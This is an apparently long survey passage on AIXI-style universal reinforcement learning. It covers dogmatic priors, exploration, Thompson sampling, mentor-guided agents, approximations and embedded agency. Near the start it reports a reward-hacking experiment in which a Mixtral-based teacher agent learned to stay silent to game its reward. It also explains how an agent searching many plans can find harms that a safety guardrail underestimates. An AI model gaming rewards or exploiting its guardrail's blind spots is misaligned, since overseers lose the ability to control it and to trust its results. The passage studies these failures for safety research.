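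Cohen and his coauthors tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher and received a reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the predictor. The agent learned to say nothing, because the student then often said nothing too, and an empty reply earned a middling reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its allowed divergence from the predictor on staying silent in the first few turns. After that, further silence added almost no divergence, because Mixtral now predicted it. GPT-3.5, another language model, compared these conversations with ones in which Mixtral played the teacher without reward training, and rated Mixtral's teacher better 89 percent of the time.

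The experiment shows an agent turning a predictor towards a simple behavior that few teachers would exhibit. The wider argument also depends on the policies with the highest rewards being generally simple, which the experiment does not show.

As a remedy, Cohen and his coauthors propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it. If three such hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, the imitator gives it 0. The resulting probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. As long as the true description of human behavior is among the plausible hypotheses, an agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the people being imitated. The requests for help become rare over time, but nobody had found an efficient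 way to build such an imitator for language models.

Scientist AI's guardrail uses uncertainty differently from the penalty. Under the penalty, an agent can take an action that the predictor gives people a 1 percent chance of taking, and this adds less than 7 bits of divergence. The guardrail can block the same action if Scientist AI gives it a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. But an agent that searches through many plans will tend to find the ones whose harm the guardrail underestimates. The 2025 paper therefore requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent and to use extra computation on doubtful cases. The 2026 theorem does not cover queries designed to fool the predictor. Papamarkou's controller is not restrained by imitation. Like the cautious imitator, it can decline to act or refer the decision to a person when it is too unsure, but only if its model of the evidence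 registers the situation as unfamiliar.

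## Whether an agent that is optimal by its own prior acts well

AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, but how well it performs in its actual environment depends on whether its prior suits that environment. The prior depends on the choice of universal computer. A bad choice causes Solomonoff's predictor to make only a limited number of additional errors, but Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that it can permanently impair AIXI's performance.

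### Why a predictor recovers from a bad prior

One universal computer can run another's programs using a compiler, a fixed-length program that translates them. If the compiler is 100 bits long, switching computers lengthens any hypothesis by at most 100 bits. The limit on the number of wrong guesses about a deterministic sequence then rises by about 140. The predictor recovers from these errors because it sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so every error lowers the weight of the hypotheses that caused it.

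An agent that wrongly believes some action would be disastrous gets no such correction, because it avoids the action.

The two-armed slot machine shows how strong such a belief has to be. With m pulls, staying with arm A, which always pays 0.6, is worth 0.6m, and first trying arm B, which pays either 1 or 0 every time, is worth 0.8m − 0.3. Now suppose the agent also believes, with probability p, that leaving arm A brings zero reward for ever, on both arms. Trying B is then worth (1 − p) × (0.8m − 0.3), which is better than staying only if

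p < 1 − 0.6m / (0.8m − 0.3)

With ten pulls, the threshold is about 0.22. It approaches 0.25 as the number of pulls grows, so an agent with p = 0.3 never tries B, however many pulls it has. Pulling A does not change p, because A gives a reward of 0.6 whether or not the trap exists, so its rewards are no evidence about the trap. If there is no trap and B gives a reward of 1, the agent misses 0.4 in reward on every pull and never learns this.

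### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter proved that a universal prior can attach a threat of this kind to almost any behavior. They start with an ordinary universal mixture, ξ, and any computable policy, π. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent does what π would do. After the first departure from π, ν gives zero reward for ever. The new mixture is

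ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. This is still a universal mixture, because it contains ξ and so gives some weight to every computable environment. (The weights in a universal prior may add up to less than one.) Leike and Hutter call the prior dogmatic, because the threat of "hell" makes AIXI conform to π as if to an ideology.

While the agent follows π, the environment ν gives each observation the same probability as ξ does. The posterior weight of ν therefore stays at

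½ / (½ + ε/2) = 1/(1 + ε)

after any amount of experience. If ε is 0.01, this is just over 99 percent. A departure from π would earn nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value is at most ε/(1 + ε), or slightly less than 0.01. AIXI thus follows π as long as it expects π to be worth more than 0.01. It may break away only when π's prospects are so poor that it has almost nothing to lose.

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do worse than chance. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy π gets every third bit right and the others wrong. AIXI with a prior that is dogmatic about π predicts a third of the bits correctly, while tossing a coin would get half right. But if the agent cares only about the next reward, as in ordinary sequence prediction, it predicts well under any universal prior, because a threat to later rewards has no effect on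 it.

A corollary is that for any computable policy and any margin, AIXI can be given a universal prior under which its value, measured from the start, differs from the policy's by less than that margin in every environment. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a margin of 0.01, AIXI only has to copy the policy for 459 steps, because later rewards can change the value by less than 0.01. If the agent's lifetime is finite, the policy need not be computable.

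The corollary also undermines the Legg-Hutter score, which depends on a universal computer too. An AIXI built on one computer can get close to the lowest possible score on a measure built on another. On some versions of the measure, an agent that does nothing scores very close to the maximum. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that the score is "entirely subjective".

For agents with a finite lifetime of m steps, Leike and Hutter constructed another computer, on which every program begins with m extra bits. Each bit determines whether the computer reverses one of the agent's m actions before passing it on. Since all patterns of reversal are equally likely, the agent's expected reward is the same whatever it does. Every policy is therefore Bayes-optimal, and AIXI's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties.

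### Would a natural prior be dogmatic?

The usual defense is that nobody would choose a computer like these, which Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural. The defense looks strong for the slot machine, because a program with a trap needs extra code. If the trap takes one extra bit, the hypotheses that include it have half the weight of the others, so p is one third and the agent never tries B. If it takes two extra bits, they have a quarter of the weight, so p is 0.2 and an agent with ten pulls tries B. Describing a trap in any ordinary programming language would take far more than two bits.

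A natural prior would also contain optimistic counterparts to these threats. A program that gives a reward of 1 forever after the agent leaves arm A is about as short as one that gives 0. If the agent assigns probability p to each program, trying B with ten pulls is worthwhile for p up to about 0.31, compared with 0.22 for the threat alone.

Turning this defense into a theorem requires a definition of "natural". One proposal is to accept a computer only if short compilers connect it, in both directions, with a trusted reference computer. Leike and Hutter calculated the compiler lengths for the dogmatic prior. Running the reference computer's programs on the dogmatic one takes about −log₂ ε extra bits, which is 10 bits when ε is one in a thousand and one bit when ε is one half. In the other direction, the compiler has to describe the reference computer, the policy and ε, but it can still be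 short if the policy is as simple as "always pull A".

A computer can therefore pass a test of this kind and still be dogmatic. The 10 bits that can keep an agent on one arm for life would cause a predictor to make at most about 14 extra wrong guesses. The test also assumes that the reference computer is natural. Markus Müller tried to avoid this assumption in 2010 by weighting each computer by how easily the others can simulate it, but found that no stable set of weights exists.

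The defense is convincing against any particular dogmatic prior, but it has not produced a guarantee for AIXI. Even a guarantee against dogmatic priors would not solve the more general problem that Bayesian agents with sensible priors also stop exploring.

### Why exploration stops

A policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall from the best attainable value, over all steps so far, shrinks to zero. Such a policy may keep making serious mistakes as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time. Hutter conjectured in 2004 that AIXI meets this standard in all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. Lattimore and Hutter describe his result as covering every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior, so a more natural choice of universal computer would not help.

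*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with no threats in it. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action always giving 0, 1/4 to its giving 1 from the start, 1/12 to its giving 1 from the next step, and ever smaller probabilities to later steps. Its discount factor is 0.9.

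At the start, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for playing safe, so the agent explores. But suppose it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action will ever pay is now 1/103. Another try costs one safe reward, which leaves 0.45 if the action never pays, and can be worth at most 1 if it does. Its value is therefore at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 = 0.455

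and the agent plays safe from then on. If the action starts paying at step 101, the agent earns half of what it could for the rest of its life. The same calculation shows that a failure at step 9 would already be enough to end exploration. By its own prior, the agent makes no mistake at any point.

Lattimore and Hutter use a similar argument to prove that, if the discount is computable, no deterministic agent, Bayesian or not, is strongly asymptotically optimal over the computable environments. Suppose the action "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of downs, because each one would bring its value well below the best attainable. With a discount factor of 0.99, a run of 29 is long enough for the proof, so there is some time T after which the agent never chooses down 29 times in a row.

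A second environment is identical up to T, but after T a run of 29 downs unlocks a reward of 1 for every further down. The agent sees no difference between the two environments, so it behaves the same way in both and never unlocks the reward. Its value stays at 0.5 or less, although playing down from any point after T would be worth at least 0.75. The second environment is computable, so the agent fails in the class as a whole.

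Lattimore and Hutter also showed that no computable deterministic policy has even the weak property. For any such policy, some computable environment runs a copy of it and gives a reward of 1 only when the agent's action differs from the copy's. Whether an uncomputable deterministic policy can have the weak property depends on the discount. Some do under geometric discounting, but none do if step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), which makes the agent's horizon grow in proportion to its age.

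### Thompson sampling

The proof about up and down depends on a last long run of downs. An agent that acts partly at random can avoid this. If it explores at step t with probability 1/t, its exploration rate falls toward zero, but the expected number of explorations keeps growing, to about 14 in the first million steps and 28 in the first trillion. AIQI's guarantee also relies on random actions.

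A less haphazard method is Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. The agent draws one environment at random, using the posterior weights as probabilities, and acts as though that environment were the real one. It does this for long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted future, which is about 459 steps with a discount factor of 0.99. It then draws again from its updated posterior.

Suppose an agent at the slot machine assigns probability 0.5 to the trap, 0.25 to B always paying 1, and 0.25 to B always paying 0. A Bayes-optimal agent with these beliefs never leaves arm A, because nothing it observes there changes the probabilities. A Thompson sampler draws "B always pays 1" a quarter of the time, and then pulls B. Its observations on A don't make that draw less likely, so it eventually tries B. The chance that it has not done so after ten draws is about 6 percent.

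*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proved that the sampler's expected shortfall approaches zero in every environment of a countable class, if the class contains the true one. This holds for any prior that gives each environment in the class some weight, including a dogmatic one. In the proof, the true environment never loses all its weight, so the agent keeps drawing it and learns what the best policy for that environment leads to. An environment that wrongly predicts higher reward loses its weight once the agent draws it and tests the prediction.

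Thompson sampling does not have strong asymptotic optimality. In some environments the agent keeps checking a possibility it can never fully rule out, such as a path that might have opened since the last visit. Each time, it follows the plan for the environment it sampled even after a better move becomes available, so its shortfall from optimal performance keeps jumping back up.

An agent that follows one hypothesis at a time can also lose a lot of reward. Leike and colleagues describe a slot machine on which one arm is known to pay slightly less than 1, and exactly one of the other arms pays 1 while the rest pay 0. Suppose the known arm pays 0.999, there are 1,000 other arms, and the agent gets 1,000 pulls. The Bayes-optimal agent stays with the known arm and earns a total of 1 less than someone who knows the best arm. The Thompson sampler searches for the best arm and earns about 500 less.

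### Exploring for information

Inq, the 2019 agent of Cohen and colleagues, mixes reward-seeking with informative actions and does have the strong property. It measures learning by information gain, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of its beliefs after an observation from its beliefs before. For each length m, it works out which m-step plan, called an expedition, has the highest expected gain. The more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take the next step, up to a limit that shrinks as expeditions get longer.

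At the slot machine with the trap, Inq learns nothing from pulling A. Pulling B and then A would reveal which of the three hypotheses is true, an average gain of 1.5 bits of information. This expected gain stays the same while Inq keeps pulling A, so the probability of exploring cannot shrink toward zero before Inq has tried B.

Exploration eventually dies out because Inq's prior contains finite uncertainty. Once little uncertainty remains, Inq's forecasts are accurate for every course of action over any fixed number of steps, including actions it rarely takes. Maximizing expected reward then gives close to the best attainable value. The proof requires a horizon that does not keep growing, since otherwise the distance the agent has to look ahead might grow faster than it can learn.

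*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter) distinguishes seeking information gain from preferring improbable observations. An agent that prefers improbable observations would watch random numbers forever.

### What thorough exploration costs

An agent that explores enough to find every better option will also find the traps. Cohen and colleagues proved this in 2020 for any agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal. Their theorem assumes that nothing the agent can do leads to almost the highest possible reward forever, but Inq and the Thompson sampler explore just as thoroughly whether or not that assumption holds.

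Suppose an agent often finds itself at the edge of a cliff and has jumped n times. Some computable environment fits everything it has seen and gives the maximum reward forever after jump n + 1. If the agent never jumped again, it would always earn less than the maximum in that environment, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore jump again, and because the same argument applies after every jump, it must jump infinitely many times. If each jump has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving 459 jumps is below 1 percent, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

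The agent avoids destruction only if it eventually stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an agent able to do much in the real world could normally destroy itself. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

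The long-run reward per pull on the slot machine shows what each policy risks. Both agents below initially assign probability 0.5 to the trap and 0.25 to each of the other possibilities.

| What is true | Bayes-optimal agent | Thompson sampler |
|---|---|---|
| B pays 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| B pays 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Leaving A brings zero for ever | 0.6 | 0 |

Under the prior they share, the Bayes-optimal agent earns 0.6 on average and the Thompson sampler earns 0.4. If there is no trap and B is equally likely to pay 1 or 0, the Bayes-optimal agent still averages 0.6, but the sampler averages 0.8. The sampler counts as asymptotically optimal in all three rows, even the last.

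Cohen and colleagues therefore think it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worth taking. This weakens the case against AIXI, since a sensible agent might not want to meet the standard that AIXI fails. But this argument does not show that AIXI acts well, because an agent with a dogmatic prior stops exploring for the same reason, and its estimate of the risk is wrong.

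The conflict disappears if every mistake is recoverable. Leike and colleagues proved that in such environments the sampler's average loss per step, compared with the best policy from the start, falls to zero. The result requires a discount under which the horizon does not grow too fast. A fixed discount factor meets this requirement because it keeps the horizon constant, but it makes recoverability a demanding condition, since the environment has to allow ever faster recovery as time passes.

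### Tests in small grids

In 2017 Aslanides and colleagues ran the first experiments on these variants of AIXI, which had previously been studied only through proofs about their long-run behavior. Their agents moved around a square grid of empty tiles, walls and reward dispensers, starting in the top left corner. An agent could sense only whether each of the four neighboring tiles was a wall. It lost 1 point for stepping on an empty tile and 10 for hitting a wall, and a dispenser gave 100 points with a fixed probability. Dispensers looked like empty tiles, so the agent had to find the best one by trying tiles and then stay there.

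Even in this setting the agents needed drastic approximations. A 6 by 6 grid with two types of tile has 2^36, or about 70 billion, possible layouts, too many to hold in memory. One version of the agents was therefore given the layout and was uncertain only about the dispenser's location, which left 36 hypotheses. Another kept separate beliefs about each tile. To plan, the agents sampled possible futures up to a fixed number of steps ahead.

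Cohen and colleagues followed the same conventions when they tested Inq in 2019. They averaged results over 50 runs, with a single dispenser that paid 1 with probability 0.75 and agents that planned six steps ahead. On a 10-by-10 grid, Inq did about as well as a Thompson sampler and as BayesExp, an agent that explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn enough. On a 20-by-20 grid, Inq again did about as well as BayesExp but beat the Thompson sampler.

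Cohen and colleagues attribute the difference to planning. When the sampler draws an environment whose dispenser is more than six steps away, it cannot plan a route there and moves at random. From a corner of the larger grid, only 28 of the 400 tiles are within six steps. The result therefore reflects the short planning horizon more than the theorems, which concern agents with unlimited computation and time. These grids also had no traps.

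The 2020 experiment added traps. Each tile of a 10 by 10 grid had a 20 percent chance of being a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every later step. Cohen and colleagues compared Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson sampler with a new agent, Mentee, which never explores on its own. When Mentee expects to learn enough, it lets a mentor choose the action. The mentor in this test avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random.

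Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than the other three agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to its mentor on about 7 percent of steps. The comparison favored Mentee, because only its mentor knew where the traps were, but it shows that an agent can learn from a safe guide and then do better than the guide.

Mentee's guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality. If its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and its horizon does not keep growing, its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often. Cohen and colleagues compare this to parents letting a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. The guarantee covers only exploration. Mentee can still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it wrongly believes the way is safe.

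## Whether a finite agent inside the world can reason this way

The theorems about AIXI concern an agent that has unlimited computation and acts on the world from outside it. No real agent meets either condition. A computer can only approximate AIXI, and the computer is itself part of the world, where someone can unplug it. Faster hardware would improve the approximation, but AIXI would still have no hypothesis in which that hardware appears.

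### Replacing programs with trees and search with samples

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) replaced AIXI's sum over all programs and its search through every possible future with methods an ordinary computer could run. They named the resulting agent MC-AIXI-CTW, after Monte Carlo sampling and context tree weighting, a data-compression method.

The agent records its history as a string of bits and predicts the next bit from the ones just before it. Its hypotheses are context trees, which are branching sets of questions about recent bits. The first question might be whether the last bit was a 1 and, if so, the second might be whether the bit before it was too. Each path ends at a leaf, where the agent counts how often a 0 or a 1 came next. If a 1 followed on all eight earlier visits to a leaf, the agent gives another 1 a probability of (8 + ½)/(8 + 1),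 or about 94 percent.

There are 458,330 trees that look back at most five bits, and the agent looked back as many as 96. Context tree weighting averages over all of them exactly without listing them. At any point a tree can either stop or ask about one more bit, and the method gives each option half the weight:

P(node) = ½ × P(counts at this node) + ½ × P(0-branch) × P(1-branch)

Each P is the probability of all the bits that have followed that context. A new bit affects only one node at each level, so the agent updates at most 97 nodes, however many trees they represent. Larger trees generally start with smaller weights, as longer programs do in AIXI.

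To plan, the agent samples possible futures from this mixture. In one test, it played a mouse looking for cheese in a maze, with four moves and 16 observations possible at each step. Looking eight steps ahead gives 64^8, or about 280 trillion, futures, even without counting differences in reward. The agent played almost perfectly with 500 samples per move. It used most of them to test moves that had scored well in earlier samples and the rest to test moves it had rarely tried. As the number of samples grows, its estimates of each move's value converge to those of a full search.

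### What the approximations achieved

Veness and his coauthors tested the agent on nine small games without giving it the rules. In one, a tiger is behind one door and gold behind another. Opening the right door earns 10, opening the wrong one costs 100, and listening costs 1 and gives the tiger's location correctly 85 percent of the time. Acting on a single report has an expected reward of

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

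so a good player listens again. Two matching reports raise the expected reward to about 6.7. The agent had to learn all this from play, and it ended up earning 1.12 per step, about as much as a player who knows the rules.

It came close to the best possible score in eight of the games, though sometimes only after a great deal of practice.

| Game | Steps of experience | Sampled futures per move | Search time per move |
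|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random opponent | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

The ninth game was a version of Pacman in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Each step takes 26 bits, so a tree that uses the last 96 bits covers fewer than four steps.

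Veness and colleagues acknowledged that context trees suit only environments that are predictable from the recent past, and that the agent could not have handled real images or sound. They also acknowledged that it needed random actions to explore, because it looked only two to twelve steps ahead and its plans therefore left out most of the later benefit of new information.

Later versions widened the range of hypotheses. In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) let the trees use yes-or-no features of the whole history, such as whether the infection rate in some group is above a certain level. Their agent tried to control a simulated epidemic among 1,133 people by vaccinating or quarantining some of them. It started with 1,489 candidate features and kept a small set that helped to predict reward. When vaccines were weak, it quarantined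 people almost constantly and ended the epidemic quickly. When they were strong, it relied mainly on vaccination, but it kept vaccinating people who were already as immune as they could be. None of its features showed clearly enough who had already been vaccinated.

That agent chose its questions once, at the start. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) removed this restriction, so new questions could be added during operation. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the resulting agent as the richest direct approximation of AIXI at that time. In all of these systems, people still supply the kinds of questions the trees can use.

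### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input but don't model where those actions come from. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but does not believe that the game is simulating the player. A program that described a world containing AIXI would have to compute AIXI's choices, which no program can do. Such a world therefore has zero weight in AIXI's prior, and no amount of evidence can raise it.

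This matters when an action could damage the agent. Suppose a robot that plans as AIXI does can take a short route, for a reward of 1, or a long route, for a reward of 0.5. It then has ten more steps, and on each it can choose a good action worth 0.9 or a poor one worth 0.2. The short route goes through water, which will damage the processor so that the robot always chooses the poor action. The true totals are 3 for the short route and 9.5 for the long one. But AIXI's formula adds up future rewards as if the agent will choose the best action at every later step, so the robot values the short route at 10 and takes it.

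The robot would not learn to avoid water from minor accidents. Suppose a few splashes had already caused brief faults, during which it chose the poor action and earned 0.2. Any hypothesis in which the poor action earns 0.2 predicted those rewards correctly. AIXI's hypotheses give no probabilities to its own actions, so the unusual choices do not count as evidence. AIXI could still avoid the water if it gave enough weight to a hypothesis in which water disables the controls, but the faults would not raise the weight of that hypothesis relative to one in which the controls keep working.

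### Predicting actions and observations together

The most direct remedy is to use a single Solomonoff mixture to predict the whole history, including the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. A program gains weight by predicting the agent's actions as well as its observations. But joint AIXI chooses its actions to maximize reward rather than sampling them from the mixture, so the usual guarantees do not apply to those actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore analyze the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

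They consider an environment that returns the agent's last action, a 0 or a 1, as its reward. AIXI's usual mixture learns this easily because a short program describes it. For the joint mixture, they prove that there is a sequence of actions for which the probability of the whole run of correct rewards shrinks to zero. The total log loss then grows without limit, even though the rewards are easy to predict.

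This happens because some programs stop printing, so the mixture assigns some probability to the history ending. For example, it might assign 0.60 to the correct reward, 0.01 to the wrong one and 0.39 to nothing further happening. Dividing by the total for the two possible rewards raises the probability of the correct one to 0.60/0.61, or about 98 percent. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, with this correction, the joint mixture eventually learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions are taken. They doubt that the result extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

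The failure also depends on the adversary. Joint AIXI might never choose the actions that cause the failure, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether the agent would behave well in practice.

### Agents that model one another

Because AIXI is absent from its own hypotheses, it also cannot model another AIXI. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied a general form of this problem. They showed that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each gives some prior weight to the strategies the others are using. The players then approach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. The condition on the players' priors, called a grain of truth, is hard to satisfy because each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others.

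*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until somebody defects, and will defect from then on. The best reply is a strategy of the same kind, so the players' beliefs can be correct. If they also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may be a strategy that neither has considered. Adding it to the strategies they consider changes their beliefs, which changes the best reply again.

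This requires a set of strategies that already contains the best replies to beliefs about that set. Leike and his coauthors built one with a reflective oracle, which Kim and Lee also use for AIQI. Each query to the oracle consists of a program, an input and a probability p. The oracle must answer "yes" if the program prints 1 on that input with a probability above p, and "no" if the probability is below p. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

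Allowing the oracle to answer at random prevents a paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether the program will print 1 with probability above one half, then print 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answered "yes" 70 percent of the time, the program would print 1 only 30 percent of the time, so the oracle should always have answered "no". But if it always answered "no", the program would always print 1, making that answer wrong. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer "yes" exactly half the time.

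An agent can use the same device to choose between two actions, a and b. It asks whether a certain program prints 1 with a probability above one half, where that program prints 1 with probability

(value of a − value of b + 1)/2

If a is worth 0.7 and b is worth 0.4, this is 0.65, so the oracle answers "yes" and the agent takes a. In a tie, the oracle may answer at random, but both actions are then equally good. A program with access to the oracle can therefore carry out the Bayes-optimal policy, so the set of strategies that the other agents consider includes this policy as well as every ordinary computable strategy.

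No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and his coauthors proved that an algorithm can approach one. Their algorithm starts with a table of approximate answers to a few questions about programs. It runs those programs for a limited time to look for contradictions, then adds questions and precision, and backtracks whenever it cannot extend the table consistently. Every answer eventually settles, but there is no general way to tell when. According to Wyeth and Hutter, AIXI may be harder to compute than a reflective oracle.

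A grain of truth does not guarantee good play in an unknown game. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The second wins only a third of the rounds, although it could win them all by repeating tails, tails, heads. Leike and colleagues show that a dogmatic prior can keep the second player from trying this. Agents that use Thompson sampling do approach a Nash equilibrium, even when they start without knowing the game.

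Kalai and Lehrer originally asked about Bayesian players who know the game, a question the 2016 paper did not fully answer. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* supplies the missing proof. A player who knows that the game is matching pennies can expect to win half the rounds by tossing a coin, so it has no reason to accept winning only a third. Near an equilibrium of this game, the players' choices are unpredictable, even though Bayesian decision theory does not require an agent to act at random. The same construction gives Self-AIXI consistent beliefs about its own policy.

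### An agent that predicts itself as part of the world

These solutions let agents model one another, but each agent still treats its own choices as separate from the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and coauthors, removes that separation. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that includes the agent and its surroundings, and the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

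Such an agent could learn from the robot's splashes. After each fault, it would give more weight to universes in which water leads to poor choices. If the agent used those predictions to estimate its later behavior, it would value the short route at 3 and take the long one.

The agent's own actions can also be evidence about other agents. Suppose it plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the other earns nothing. An agent that considers its choice independent of its twin's will defect, because defecting earns at least 0.2 more whatever the twin does. But suppose the agent expects the twin to make the same choice as itself with probability 0.9. The expected rewards are then

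cooperate: 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

defect: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28

and the agent cooperates. It would do so for any probability of a match above about 71 percent.

The universal prior favors this kind of expectation. Describing a universe with two copies of a 1,000-bit agent takes the agent's program only once, plus a few bits to say that it appears twice. Describing two unrelated agents of that length would take about 2,000 bits. Meulemans and his coauthors prove that, under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

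Decision theorists disagree about whether the agent should act on this information. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, which here is cooperation. Causal decision theory considers only an action's effects, and since the agent's choice does not affect its twin's, it recommends defection. Meulemans and his coauthors favor the evidential view for agents of this kind, partly because recognizing similarities improves their predictions. But people who agree that the twin will probably match the agent's choice can still disagree about what the agent should do.

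The universal version of the theory still needs a grain of truth. Meulemans and his coauthors obtain it with a new predictor, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which they prove exists. It can make consistent predictions about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Genewein and colleagues think this work addresses both AIXI's absence from its own hypotheses and its inability to consider other agents like itself. The work does not make the ideal agent small enough to fit inside the world it predicts.

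### The big-world argument

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argue that the world is always far larger than any agent in it. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that such a world seems to keep changing from the agent's point of view, because the agent cannot represent all of it at once. The agent should therefore keep learning instead of looking for one final solution.

An agent with limited memory can predict better by continually changing its estimate than by settling on one, even if the world follows a fixed rule. Suppose a source prints a thousand 1s, then a thousand 0s, and repeats this forever. An agent with enough memory to count to a thousand can learn to predict every symbol. A smaller agent can store only one number, its current probability of a 1. If it has to fix that number, the best choice is one half, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every symbol.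 If it changes the number to match the last symbol, it is wrong only once every thousand symbols, and its average squared error is 0.001.

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes two tests for a simulated world that poses this problem. Extra capacity should always help an agent, without diminishing returns, and the best agent of any finite size should never stop learning.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the argument by placing the agent inside a computation. One of its examples is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends on its own color and those of its eight neighbors. The grid can simulate any computer, so a finite patch of it can be an agent, with inputs and outputs at its edges.

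The size of the patch limits what the agent can do. An agent with 20 internal cells has 2^20, or about a million, internal states, so if its input stays constant, it must start repeating itself within about a million steps. The rules of the game fit in a few lines, but the color of one cell 100 steps from now can depend on the current colors of 40,401 cells. An agent may therefore know the rules exactly and still lack the memory to predict the world with them.

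Lewandowski and his coauthors give an agent an objective called interactivity to show that it must also keep learning. Interactivity is the complexity of the agent's future behavior minus the complexity that remains once its past behavior is known. An agent scores low if it repeats one action, because its behavior is simple, or if it acts at random, because its past does not help to predict its future. In the practical version, the agent compares the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a frozen copy. They prove that an agent maximizing this score does worse if it stops learning.

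That conclusion follows largely from how the objective is defined, since a predictor that stops learning is identical to its frozen copy and scores zero. The theorem does not show that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as winning at chess, must learn forever. The task is still useful for testing learning methods. When Lewandowski and colleagues tested neural networks on it, deep linear networks maintained their scores and larger ones did better, while the scores of a common nonlinear type collapsed.

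### Bayesian updating or fixed hypotheses?

A changing world is not in itself a problem for Bayesian inference, because a hypothesis can describe change. Solomonoff's mixture, for instance, contains a short program for the source that alternates every thousand symbols. Meulemans and his coauthors point out that a Bayesian mixture with a grain of truth converges to correct predictions without assuming that the future resembles the past.

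The difficulty is that a finite agent may have no true hypothesis. Veness and his coauthors give a bound that still applies in this case. For each hypothesis with prior weight w, the mixture's expected total squared error is at most

ln(1/w) + D

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the hypothesis from the true environment over the whole history. For a true hypothesis, D is zero, and the total error stays finite. For a false one, D can grow forever.

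How fast D grows depends on the agent's hypotheses. If a small Bayesian agent faces the alternating source and considers only coins with a fixed bias, its best hypothesis is a fair coin, for which D grows by about 693 per thousand symbols. The agent's estimate of the bias settles near one half and changes less and less. If the agent also considers the hypothesis that the source repeats its last symbol with probability 0.999 and otherwise switches, D grows by only about 8 per thousand symbols. This hypothesis is also false, because the real source switches on a strict schedule, but it lets the agent predict correctly again after one mistake at each switch. The agent then does as well as the non-Bayesian agent that copied the last symbol, and it needs hardly any memory.

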